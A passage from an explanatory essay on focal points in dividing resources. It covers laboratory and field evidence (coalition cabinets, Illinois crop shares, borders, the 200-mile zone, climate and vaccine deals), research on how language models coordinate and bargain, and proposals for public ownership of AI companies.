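Jackson and Xing also paired players across the two countries, and these pairs coordinated less often and earned less than pairs from the same country. Players were also better at predicting what people from their own country would do. According to the Santa Fe Institute's account of the study, players in the two countries differed in both their expectations and their strategies. These results are the most direct evidence that a division can be focal within one society and less reliable between two. However, the study compared only two countries, and the players were individuals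 who had small sums at stake and could not talk first.

The mixed pairs might have struggled only because Americans like equality more, but cultural differences can also matter when there is nothing to divide because every outcome pays both players the same. *Collectivism-individualism*, a 2020 study, compared Israeli and Chinese players in silent coordination games of this kind and found that the two groups used different strategies and were not equally successful. Since payoffs could not guide the players, the difference must have come from how they read the labels or how they reasoned about the other player.

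Repeated contact might solve the problem by letting people set a shared precedent. In earlier experiments, pairs of American students who played a coordination game repeatedly almost always settled on the arrangement that was best for both. The Brookings Institution describes a similar experiment with 122 high- and low-caste men in ten villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. A player who tried to cooperate lost money if his partner did not. High-caste men were less likely than low-caste men to try again after such a loss, and the researchers think many took it as an insult. As a result, high-caste men had more difficulty establishing the arrangement that paid both players more.

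## Real divisions among parties, firms and states

Researchers can change one cue in an experiment and leave everything else the same, but they can't do that with a coalition government or a border. A division that looks focal may therefore also reflect bargaining power, law or efficiency. The advantage of field data is that the stakes are large and the parties have to live with the result.

### Cabinet posts

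Parties that form a coalition government must divide the ministries, usually without a law that sets their shares. Laboratory players mostly ignored extra votes that gave them no extra power, but in real cabinets a party's seats predict its share of the ministries well, consistent with Gamson's law.

Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, examined 910 member parties of 308 governments in 16 parliamentary democracies. When a straight line is fitted to the data, as is usual, a party's share of the ministries is about 7 percent plus 0.8 times its share of the coalition's seats, and the line explains about 90 percent of the variation. Small parties get somewhat more than their proportional share and large parties somewhat less.

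A straight line ignores the fact that the shares must add up to 100 percent. If two parties contribute 25 and 75 percent of the seats, the line gives them 27 and 67 percent of the ministries, and nobody gets the rest. Martin and Vanberg avoid this by comparing ratios. For a two-party government, their average estimate amounts to

P₁/P₂ = (S₁/S₂)^0.71,

where P is a party's share of the ministries and S is its share of the seats. An exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality, and an exponent of 0 would mean an equal split. In the example, the larger party gets about 2.2 times as many ministries as the smaller one, not three times as many, for a split of roughly 69–31. Real cabinets therefore fall between the two simplest divisions, though closer to the proportional one. They also vary. The estimates for 148 of the 308 governments were significantly below the old straight-line figure, and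 17 were significantly above it.

Small parties may get part of their bonus because ministries are indivisible. A partner with 3 percent of the seats will seldom join for less than one ministry, which is almost 7 percent of a cabinet of 15. Gamson's law also fits presidential systems less well, because the president's party tends to take more than its proportional share.

Standard bargaining theory predicts a large advantage for the party that leads coalition negotiations, but the division of cabinet posts does not show one. *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi party systems* (Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues, 2016) found that bargaining models help predict which parties will enter a government, but that those parties then divide the ministries by a norm of proportionality. This is what we would expect if power determined who joined and a focal point determined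 the shares.

Proportional shares have other explanations, however. Royce Carroll and Gary Cox proposed in 2007 that allies promise each other proportional shares before an election so that each has a reason to campaign hard, which would make the rule efficient. Cox (2021), in *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*, derives proportional shares from power. In that model, any group of legislators who could deprive the government of its majority must have a say in the deal, whether or not they form a party, so a party with more legislators has more people to satisfy. Seats are both the obvious basis for dividing cabinet posts and a source of power, so we cannot tell from the cabinet data which of these matters more.

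### Crop shares

Farm contracts allow a better test, because researchers can measure what each farm's land is worth. A landowner can lease a farm for cash or for a share of the crop. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied 935 share contracts from a 1995 survey of tenants in Illinois. The parties could have chosen any percentage, and a different one for each crop. Nearly all chose a single fraction with a denominator of two, three or five.

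In northern Illinois, 95 percent of the contracts split the crop equally. In the south, only 14 percent did, while 54 percent gave the tenant two-thirds and 31 percent three-fifths. Southern soil is poorer on average, so tenants there need a larger share to earn a similar income. But within each region the shares hardly varied with soil quality, even though the best farms in a county could be nearly twice as productive as the worst. Southern tenants also tended to get a larger share than northern tenants on equally good land, although wages were lower in the south.

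Young and Burke explain this with a model in which landlords care about their income but also prefer simple fractions and the terms their neighbours use. If all the available fractions are equally simple, the patterns that last longest are those with a high value of

total income to landlords + γ × number of neighbouring pairs with the same contract,

where γ is the strength of the pressure to conform. In their example, farms in the north produce $85 or $70 of net income, farms in the south produce $70 or $60, and a tenant must earn at least $32. Shares come in steps of 10 percent. With no pressure to conform, tenants get 40 percent on the best land, 50 percent on the middling land and 60 percent on the worst. With moderate pressure, most of the north settles on 50 percent and most of the south on 60.

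Stronger pressure to conform makes each region more uniform but does not merge the two customs. A single custom would have to give tenants 60 percent of the crop, because tenants on the poorest land would refuse a smaller share, and every northern landlord would then lose a tenth of the crop. With two customs, only neighbours along the boundary have mismatched contracts. The model reproduces the Illinois pattern, but Young and Burke could not test it directly because the survey located farms only by county.

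The uniform shares might be misleading if tenants on good land repaid their landlords in some other way. Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, checked this with data from more than 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994. When two northern farms have soil ratings ten points apart, the better one yields about 10.4 more bushels of corn per acre with the same work and materials, and its tenant keeps half of the extra. To justify that extra income with more work or materials, the tenant would have to raise the yield by about twice as much as the soil alone does. But yields rose with soil quality no faster than they would have under standard methods, so tenants on better land were collecting money that competition should have given to the landlord.

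Burke also found no sign that the extra income compensated tenants for greater risk. Landlords might have paid it to avoid searching for new tenants, but this would make sense only if a search cost at least $64,000 on a typical farm, about three times what its tenant earned in a year. Tenants may still provide benefits that the data do not record, such as looking after the soil.

Allen and Lueck (2007), in *Customs and Incentives in Contracts*, offer an efficiency explanation. A larger share of the crop gives a tenant more reason to work hard, but also more reason to exhaust the soil. The best share balances these effects, and in their model it is never below one-half. The contracts they collected fit that prediction and also show how much the usual share varies from place to place.

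| Region | Most common share for the farmer | Portion of share contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 1995 | 1/2 | 82% |
| Kansas, 2000 | 2/3 | 68–79% |
| Louisiana, 1992 | 4/5 | 39% |
| Nebraska and South Dakota, 1986 | 2/3 | 33% |
| British Columbia, 1979 | 3/4 | 26% |

Allen and Lueck point out that cash rents are much less uniform than shares. In Nebraska and South Dakota, three fractions covered 94 percent of the share contracts, while the cash contracts had 140 different rents. If people simply wanted to avoid haggling, they should have settled on a few standard rents as well. Still, the most common cash rents were round numbers, such as $50 or $100 an acre.

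Their explanation for simple fractions depends on the best farmers ending up on the best land, and Burke found no evidence of that in Illinois. Efficiency can therefore explain why southern tenants get more on average, but it doesn't easily explain why two neighbours with very different soils use the same fraction. These contracts are some of the strongest field evidence that a focal division can persist even when it costs one side money.

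### House prices

The buyer and seller of a house usually have no custom that sets the price. Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015), in *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, found that final prices in a large set of American sales bunched sharply at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000. They conclude that neither list prices nor rounding for convenience easily explains the pattern.

*Do Rounding-Off Heuristics Matter?* (2023), which uses confidential records of individual offers, shows that list prices cluster at numbers such as $349,999, while buyers' offers and final prices cluster at round ones. The parties therefore seem to move to a round number during the negotiation, rather than simply agreeing to a round list price. Some of the bunching could still arise without any mutual expectation, if buyers like to offer round sums and sellers accept them.

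Round numbers can also convey information. *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2015) studied millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 5 to 8 percent lower than items listed at nearby precise prices, but the offers came 6 to 11 days sooner and the items were more likely to sell. Impatient sellers may choose a round price to show that they will bargain. *The Numbers Game* (Mateen, Qian and colleagues) found a similar pattern in housing, where round list prices drew more aggressive counteroffers and precise ones led to higher final prices. These findings explain the effect of a round opening price, but not why bargaining from a list price of $349,999 should end on a round number.

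The market determines whether a house sells for around $350,000 or $650,000. A round number, as a focal point, only helps the buyer and seller close the final gap of a few thousand dollars.

### Old borders and legal claims

States bargaining over land can fight if they fail to agree, so military power always affects the outcome, but law may still help them find where to settle. Huth, Croco and Appel (2011), in *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?*, studied territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000. They argue that law creates a focal point only when the relevant principles are unambiguous and clearly favour one side. A signed boundary treaty might do this, but competing accounts of who settled the land would not. Huth and his colleagues found strong support for their prediction that such a focal point makes a peaceful settlement easier.

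In *Bringing Law to the Table* (2013), the same researchers looked at the terms of every negotiated settlement of a territorial dispute in that period. States with a strong legal advantage were more likely to get favourable terms, and those without a strong claim were more likely to get unfavourable ones.

Besides attracting attention, however, a legal claim improves a state's chances in court, and so its fallback if talks fail. It may also win support from other governments. Allee and Huth (2006), in *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes*, compared reasons for taking a dispute to a court or arbitrator and found considerable support for the idea that a ruling gives leaders political cover at home for concessions. The data show that clear law is associated with settlement, but not how much of that association comes from shared expectations.

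Old administrative lines are closer to a pure label. When Spain's American colonies became independent, they generally took the colonial boundaries as their starting point, and African governments agreed in 1964 to respect the borders they had inherited. The Soviet republics became states within their existing boundaries in 1991. *The Making of the Territorial Order* (2011), by David Carter and Hein Goemans, finds that most new international borders in the twentieth century followed earlier administrative frontiers, rather than ethnic divisions or lines that would be easy to defend. Borders that did so led to fewer territorial disputes later, and those disputes were much less likely to become military confrontations.

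Carter and Goemans argue that an old line gives negotiators a place to stop and lets people on both sides know where authority will lie afterwards. The second advantage is partly efficiency, because courts, roads and land records already follow the line. Governments may also find it easier to keep an old line in places where they were unlikely to fight anyway, which would make the line's effect look larger than it is.

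Politics sometimes overrides an inherited border. Goemans and Kenneth Schultz mapped disputed and undisputed stretches of African borders in a 2017 study and found that ethnic politics was the most important source of claims, while features of the border itself were secondary. Russia had accepted Ukraine's Soviet-era boundary in treaties but invaded when its government thought it could gain more by force.

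### Two hundred nautical miles

States had no old administrative lines to inherit at sea. Today a coastal state controls the fish and minerals within 200 nautical miles of its shore, in its exclusive economic zone. The 200-mile figure arose almost by accident. Ann Hollick recounted in 1977 that in the 1940s Chile's whaling industry wanted protection from foreign fleets and would have been satisfied with about 50 miles. Its lawyers looked for a precedent and found the neutrality zone that the American republics had declared in 1939. On a published map, that zone seemed to extend about 200 miles from Chile.

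Chile claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles in 1947, and Peru followed within weeks. Ecuador joined them in a 1952 declaration. The United States and other maritime powers rejected the claims for years, while Ecuador and Peru seized American tuna boats. At United Nations conferences in 1958 and 1960, states failed to agree even on the width of the territorial sea, the coastal strip in which a state has nearly full sovereignty.

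Separating rights to resources from rights of passage made agreement possible. In the early 1970s, Kenya proposed a zone in which the coastal state would own the resources but foreign ships could still pass freely. The naval powers cared most about free passage, and many of them had long coastlines, so they also stood to gain the resources of a large area of ocean. By 1975, the 200-mile zone was in the draft of a new treaty. Over the next two years, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community adopted 200-mile fishing limits without waiting for the treaty, which countries signed in 1982.

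Interests explain why coastal states wanted a wide zone and naval powers insisted on free passage, but not why the limit is 200 miles rather than 150 or 250, since neither fish nor the seabed changes at that distance everywhere. The best explanation for the number is that several states had already claimed it and no alternative was as prominent. However, this is only one case, with no comparison to a negotiation that lacked such a precedent.

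The focal number also left landlocked states with only a weak right to share in surplus fish. Where two coasts are less than 400 miles apart, the zones overlap, so the number does not determine the boundary. International courts now usually begin with a line equally distant from both coasts and then consider whether to adjust it.

### Climate burdens

Climate negotiators have the opposite problem, because several fairness rules are equally easy to see. Suppose country A has 100 million people, country B has 400 million, and each emits 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A produced three-quarters of their combined past emissions, and together they must now cut their annual emissions by half.

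| Rule | A may emit | B may emit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 500 | 500 |
| Equal emissions per person | 200 | 800 |
| Cuts in proportion to past emissions | 250 | 750 |

Country A does much better under the first rule than under the other two. A fourth rule would make the richer country cut more.

For *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (2010), Lange, Löschel and colleagues surveyed people around the world who worked on international climate policy, asking which fairness rules they thought different countries and groups of countries supported. A rule's economic cost to a region helped to explain how much support respondents thought it had there. Respondents were also more likely to give a favourable reason for a region's use of fairness arguments, such as a real concern for fairness, if the region was their own or supported their preferred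 rule.

This resembles the self-serving bias in the laboratory lawsuit, but the survey cannot show how much of it was sincere. A negotiator may believe that the cheaper rule is fairer, or may only be making the argument that helps their side.

Members of the public can be just as partial. In *A fair share* (2013), Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues asked Americans and Chinese people to choose among rules for sharing the cost of cutting emissions, and each group favoured the rule that would cost its own country least. Americans preferred a rule based on current emissions and least liked one that gave each person an equal right to emit. Chinese respondents preferred a rule based on historical emissions and least liked the one based on current emissions.

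More recent evidence supports equal shares more strongly. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025) asked people about a worldwide limit on emissions that would make polluters pay and divide the revenue equally among all adults. They told respondents in rich countries that the average person there would lose money. About three-quarters of respondents in the four European countries surveyed supported the plan, as did just over half of Americans.

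The two results are compatible because Carlsson and colleagues made people choose between rules, while Fabre and colleagues asked whether one plan was acceptable. Someone can accept a plan and still prefer a cheaper one. Acceptance may matter more than preference for a focal point, since Schelling's players often took the worse share when they could see no other way to agree. But survey respondents do not negotiate, and a government may expect its opponents to demand more than their own citizens would settle for.

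Governments have so far avoided choosing a rule for dividing the burden of climate change. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set separately negotiated targets for industrial countries, and the 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own. For climate finance, governments have agreed on round totals: $100 billion a year in a 2009 deal, and at least $300 billion a year by 2035 in a 2024 deal. Neither deal set how much each rich country would pay. The totals are focal, but the principles for dividing the burden still compete. Power also helps explain what governments left out, since a large emitter can refuse any division it dislikes.

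### A fifth of the vaccines

Poorer countries were among the last to get COVID-19 vaccines. In negotiations over the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, they did not want to share samples of dangerous viruses without a claim on the products that companies would make from them. The Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that negotiators agreed in April 2025 that each participating manufacturer would share a fixed percentage of its production during a pandemic.

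The agreement, which countries adopted the following month, sets a target of 20 percent of a company's vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. The company must donate at least 10 percent of its production to the organization and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for it at affordable prices. A 2011 agreement on pandemic influenza had already given vaccine makers the options of donating at least 10 percent of their output or reserving at least 10 percent at affordable prices. The first full draft of the new agreement, in early 2023, combined these two options into a total of 20 percent, which did not change during two years of disputes over almost everything else.

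Twenty percent is far below the poorer countries' share of the world's population, so an equal split per person does not explain it. Nor does medical need, which nobody can know before a pandemic starts. Negotiators may have settled on 20 percent because it is a round number with a precedent, but bargaining power could also explain it. The companies and their host countries had the vaccines, and a much larger share might have driven them away. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, withdrew from the talks before they ended.

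The percentage also does not settle who owes it or when. Countries must settle those questions in an annex on sharing pathogens and their benefits before they can sign the agreement. In May 2026, they gave themselves another year to finish the annex. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes rival African and European proposals that differ over who may hold the samples and genetic data, on what conditions they may share them, and when a company's obligations begin. More than 80 countries had proposed standard contracts in late 2025, but negotiators still disagreed over whether to write full contracts into the annex or only minimum terms.

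Another round in September ended without consensus, although delegates thought their positions were getting closer (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, governments again committed to finishing the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

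## How language models divide and coordinate

In the disputes described so far, people decided what to propose and what to accept. Companies and governments may give some of that work to language models, which can draft proposals, predict what the other side will accept or negotiate directly. If a model tends to choose a different division from the one most people find obvious, a negotiator who relies on it may aim for a division that the other side doesn't expect.

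### Matching answers without communicating

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people. It reused questions from a 2010 study by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, with participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list, such as five prizes or five times of the week. Participants either picked whatever they liked, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to choose the same option as a partner.

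The researchers measured agreement with the coordination index, which is the probability that two different players drawn at random chose the same option:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. It is almost the same as the expected coordination rate in the earlier experiments, but it leaves out the chance of drawing the same player twice. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised score, on which random choice earns about 1. If 30 of 50 players choose one of five options and five players choose each of the others, the index is 39 percent and the normalised score is 1.9.

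The table shows average normalised scores when the players were trying to match. Llama models come from Meta and Qwen models from Alibaba.

| Players | Amsterdam questions | Nottingham questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.14 |
| Llama models, culture prompt | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Qwen models, culture prompt | 2.80 | 2.31 |

Each of these scores comes from comparing models within one family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, the models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. So two models from the same developer may agree easily even when models from rival developers would settle on different answers.

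Much of the models' agreement seems to come from the models being alike rather than from anticipating a partner's choice. On the Nottingham questions, people scored 1.20 when they picked freely and 2.18 when they tried to match. The Llama models already scored 2.21 when picking freely, and trying to match raised this only to 2.50.

That kind of agreement does not help a model coordinate with a person. When Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with the human participants' answers, the mixed group scored lower than people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

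### Which options the models chose

Some of the differences appear in individual questions. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose to win money rather than chocolate, champagne, a trophy or nothing, while the models most often chose chocolate. People mostly chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, while the models tended to choose whichever came first. Many models chose 1979 from a list of five years because it was the only prime number.

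Aharon and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.2, to sort the options by what made them stand out. On the Nottingham questions, GPT-oss-120B mostly chose central options, meaning those in the middle of a range or pattern, whereas people relied on a wider mix of cues. On the Amsterdam questions, its choices were more evenly spread. In a division of money, the central option would often be the equal split, but these questions did not involve dividing anything.

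Raising the GPT-oss models' reasoning effort from low to medium or high did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option in the list, which was not the same for every player because the researchers had shuffled the lists.

A prompt about culture helped much more. It described the model as being in Nottingham, for example, and its partner as a person from the same city. With this prompt, the pooled models matched or exceeded the human scores in both cities. On the question about times of the week, they almost always chose Saturday night, as most people had. The prompt also narrowed the gap in the mixed groups of people and GPT-oss-120B to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. However, the standard prompt had described the partner as another language model, so the culture prompt changed both the partner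 and the place, and the experiment does not show which change mattered more.

The human answers are more than 15 years old and come from a small number of people in two European cities. The main results also cover only open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their full reasoning is visible. Aharon and colleagues report results for GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as a supplement.

### Conventions in groups of models

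Models that interact repeatedly can also develop a shared precedent. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a word, gaining points if the words match and losing points otherwise. The agents remember only their own recent rounds. Ashery and colleagues found in 2025 that groups of models reliably converged on one word from a list of ten, according to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026). Groups sometimes settled on a word that their members rarely chose on their own, which *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* calls a collective bias.

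In small groups, chance events early on can determine which word the group adopts. Flint and colleagues studied larger groups by simulating agents that chose words with the same probabilities as four real models. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. The convention that a large population of copies adopts may therefore be predictable even if a small population's is not.

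A minority of agents can overturn a convention. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six agents that always used a different word converted a group of 24 to that word within 162 interactions. This was a single run with one model, which the researchers chose because it converged.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether such conventions emerge from the models' interaction. The naming game is well known, so the models may be reproducing what they learned about it in training, and the results would look the same either way. The same doubt applies to any published game, including the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions.

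The naming game also rewards both agents equally whichever word they agree on. Among people, a ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to disrupt coordination, so these results are weak evidence of how models would settle on an unequal division.

### Dividing discs with people

Aharon and colleagues used a version of the bargaining table to test a conflict of interest. Each player assigned every disc to themselves or the other player. If both assigned a disc to the same player, that player received its value. If they disagreed, both lost 20 percent of its value. The human choices came from 93 university students in a 2020 study by Dor Mizrahi and colleagues.

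The table gives total payoffs across the games when different players took the blue side against human choices on the orange side.

| Blue player | Blue payoff | Orange payoff | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| A rule giving each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| A rule claiming every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

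Both sides did better when GPT-oss-120B replaced the human blue player. The result was similar when the model played orange; it earned 33.6 and the human side earned 27.7. Its payoffs were near those of the rule that follows the closeness cue, which suggests the cue guided many of its choices.

The model could have earned more by claiming everything, because the people it played against often conceded and the penalty for a disputed disc was only a fifth of its value. But if both players claimed everything, each would lose 20.8. A company whose rival used a cooperative model might therefore be tempted to use an aggressive one, and both would lose if the rival did the same.

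### Offers, demands and votes

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of models in standard bargaining games, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the total, close to the usual human offer, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

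In Nash's demand game, Anthropic's models demanded an average of 32 to 41 percent of the money. Two players making such demands would always agree, but they would leave 18 to 36 percent unclaimed. Most of the people in Schelling's version asked for exactly half. Affonso reports only averages, so we can't tell how often the models asked for half.

Models differed far more in how often they cooperated than in what they demanded when bargaining. In games where each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better by cooperating, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 percent over successive versions. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50 to 1.5 percent, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. Affonso tested the most capable models only once in each condition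 and only against fixed strategies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, and these may behave differently, given how much the rates changed between earlier versions.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied votes among three parties. Copies of one model spoke for the parties, and Ali told each copy to do as well as it could for the party it represented. The proposer picked a plan from a list, and then all three voted on it. One game required a unanimous vote and used the following list.

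| Plan | Proposer | Second party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second party's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Proposer's choice | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second party voted against the proposer's choice, so everyone got the payoffs for no agreement. The proposer would have gained from either compromise.

This was the usual result in 60 such games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B. The party at risk always asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but only six games ended with one. When Ali showed the proposer how many parties would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about half the time. The voters did better than the proposers: they approved every plan that helped all three parties, and the party that stood to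 lose from a plan always voted against it.

In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, changing the voting rule had a large effect. When interests conflicted, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, and all 15 left one party worse off than no agreement would have. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Human groups also leave people out under majority rule, but they reached agreement under unanimity far more often than GPT-4.1 did. The comparison is imperfect because Ali's proposers had to choose from a list and had only one chance. The game shown above had no exactly equal division, so the experiment does not test whether an equal split would have solved the problem.

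### Negotiating for someone else

In many of these games, the model played for itself, whereas a negotiating agent normally acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it represents. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that under American agency law, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and stay within its authority. If instructed to ask for more, a model in this role might ignore a division it would otherwise choose.

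Simply telling models to be selfish has not consistently made them so. When Aharon and colleagues told GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff in bargaining, it averaged 27.3, slightly less than the 28.5 it earned without the instruction. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 ultimatum games in which the responder could reject an offer and wait for another, for up to five rounds. They told six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to be greedy, fair or selfless. Pairs of fair agents always agreed, usually at once on an equal split. Greedy and selfless agents described their strategies as expected, but their divisions were less extreme than the researchers would have predicted for people with those attitudes. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences moderates how the models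 act. However, Ali's proposers had similar instructions and pursued their own group's advantage even when they lost the deal by doing so.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated trades of their real belongings for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint, $65. The midpoint helped them agree, but it depended on the two opening figures. In another version of the market, a weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

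Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently did not notice they were at a disadvantage.

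Other evidence suggests that instructions matter much more. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini and met in about 120,000 negotiations over purchases, leases and jobs. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but claimed less value in those deals. Agents with more dominant prompts claimed more value. With so many negotiations, researchers could detect effects that would be invisible in a market of a few hundred deals.

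*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, compares agents that followed people's written instructions with people who negotiated for themselves. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's and depended systematically on who had written the instructions. The parties bargained over a used car, with $4,000 to divide between buyer and seller. About 35 percent of deals between people split that amount equally, compared with about 14 percent of deals between agents. These figures come from *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated customers and has a commercial interest in showing that instructions matter. They still need to be checked against the study itself.

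The results of *Agentic Interactions* and *Project Deal* may differ because of how the studies were set up. In *Agentic Interactions*, participants wrote a full strategy for each role and every agent used the same model, so instructions were the main thing that could differ. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic's employees gave a short interview, and some had a stronger model than others. The asking prices they set still affected what their items sold for, although a request to bargain aggressively did not. A model's habit of offering half is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with a detailed strategy and a minimum price.

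These agents could also close a deal without human approval. A government or a large company would probably make the final decision itself and keep the power to change the instructions during the talks. The people on both sides would then still have to accept any division that two models easily agreed on.

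## Proposals for dividing the ownership and control of advanced AI

The parties to a negotiation over advanced AI could divide its income, the ownership of the companies that build it, or control over its development. A tax that pays for benefits distributes some of the income to people who own no part of the companies. Shares give their holders part of a company's value and often a vote. Control is the power to decide what a company builds, when it releases a model and when it must stop. A government can have that power without owning any shares.

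OpenAI's structure separates ownership from control. When the company reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26 percent of the equity, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent, but the foundation kept the right to appoint the board. Later investment has changed the percentages.

### Public ownership in the United States

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began pitching a public stake to the Trump administration in 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. The *Financial Times* reported in July that the company had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its equity. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) explains that other leading American AI companies would also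 give 5 percent, and a government fund would hold the shares. The proposed fund is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend.

Because every company would give the same percentage, each would contribute in proportion to its value. OpenAI argues that the public should share in the gains from AI. But Semafor describes the fund as one of "donated equity", so the companies would be giving the public shares it had no existing right to.

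In a June press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders makes the stronger claim that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge and on what millions of people have written and made. His bill would therefore give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. The official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, explains how this would work.

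1. A company qualifies once it takes in $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics.
2. Within 90 days, it must separate its AI business from its other businesses.
3. It pays a one-time tax of 50 percent of its equity, in shares instead of cash.
4. A sovereign wealth fund, meaning an investment fund that the state owns, holds the shares and pays out 5 percent of their market value each year. The money goes to direct payments and to needs such as health care and housing.
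5. A seven-member commission manages the fund and votes its shares. The president nominates the members from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate confirms them. No more than four can belong to one party.

The summary requires companies to hand over their equity "in exact proportion" to what is outstanding. This appears to mean that a company with several classes of stock must give up half of each, so its founders could not keep all the shares that carry extra votes. A company that issues new shares to meet the requirement would have to double the number in existence for the public fund to own half. Issuing only half as many new shares as already exist would give the fund a third.

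A shareholder with exactly half the votes can block any decision that needs a majority, but cannot pass one if all other shareholders oppose it. In practice, many small shareholders do not vote, so the commission would usually win. Sanders also wants the public to have "an equal representation on each company's board", according to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which supports his goals but prefers another plan. An evenly split board could deadlock. If the commission decides by majority, four of its members could cast half the votes at every large AI company in the country.

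The proposals also differ in how much money they would share. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. OpenAI's 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. The table applies the bill's 5 percent annual payout to the fund, to OpenAI's 5 percent, and to a 5 percent stake in every company the bill covers, assuming a population of 340 million.

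| Public stake | Value of the fund | Annual payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all companies covered by the bill | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50% of all companies covered by the bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

Even these payments may be hard to make. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he did not expect normal dividends for a very long time. Until companies start paying them, the public would own valuable shares but receive little income from them.

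### Disputes over the public's claim

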